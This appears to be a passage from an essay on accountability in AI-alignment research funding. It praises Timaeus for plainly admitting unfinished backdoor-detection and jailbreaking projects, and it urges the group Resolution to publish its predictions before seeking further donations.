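Hoogland's account of the four applications is also a good example of how to report failures. He said plainly that Timaeus had built no backdoor detector and had not done the jailbreaking project, although a vaguer summary of the papers that followed would have sounded better. But his account came more than a year after the funded work stopped, and around the time Coefficient Giving was committing far larger sums.

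Resolution has promised to report obstacles to alignment. It intends to look for evidence that alignment is hard as well as for ways to achieve it, and its founders stayed outside the AI companies partly so that they could speak loudly about any obstacles. That promise doesn't extend to failed predictions. Evidence that alignment is harder than people thought could attract more money to the field, but a failed SLT prediction would embarrass the people who made it.

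The organisation will soon have reasons to define success precisely. It plans to seek larger sums from other donors once it has shown that its partly automated research works, and it has a small budget to give to other researchers. It could publish its predictions before it first asks those donors for money, and ask its own grantees for theirs.
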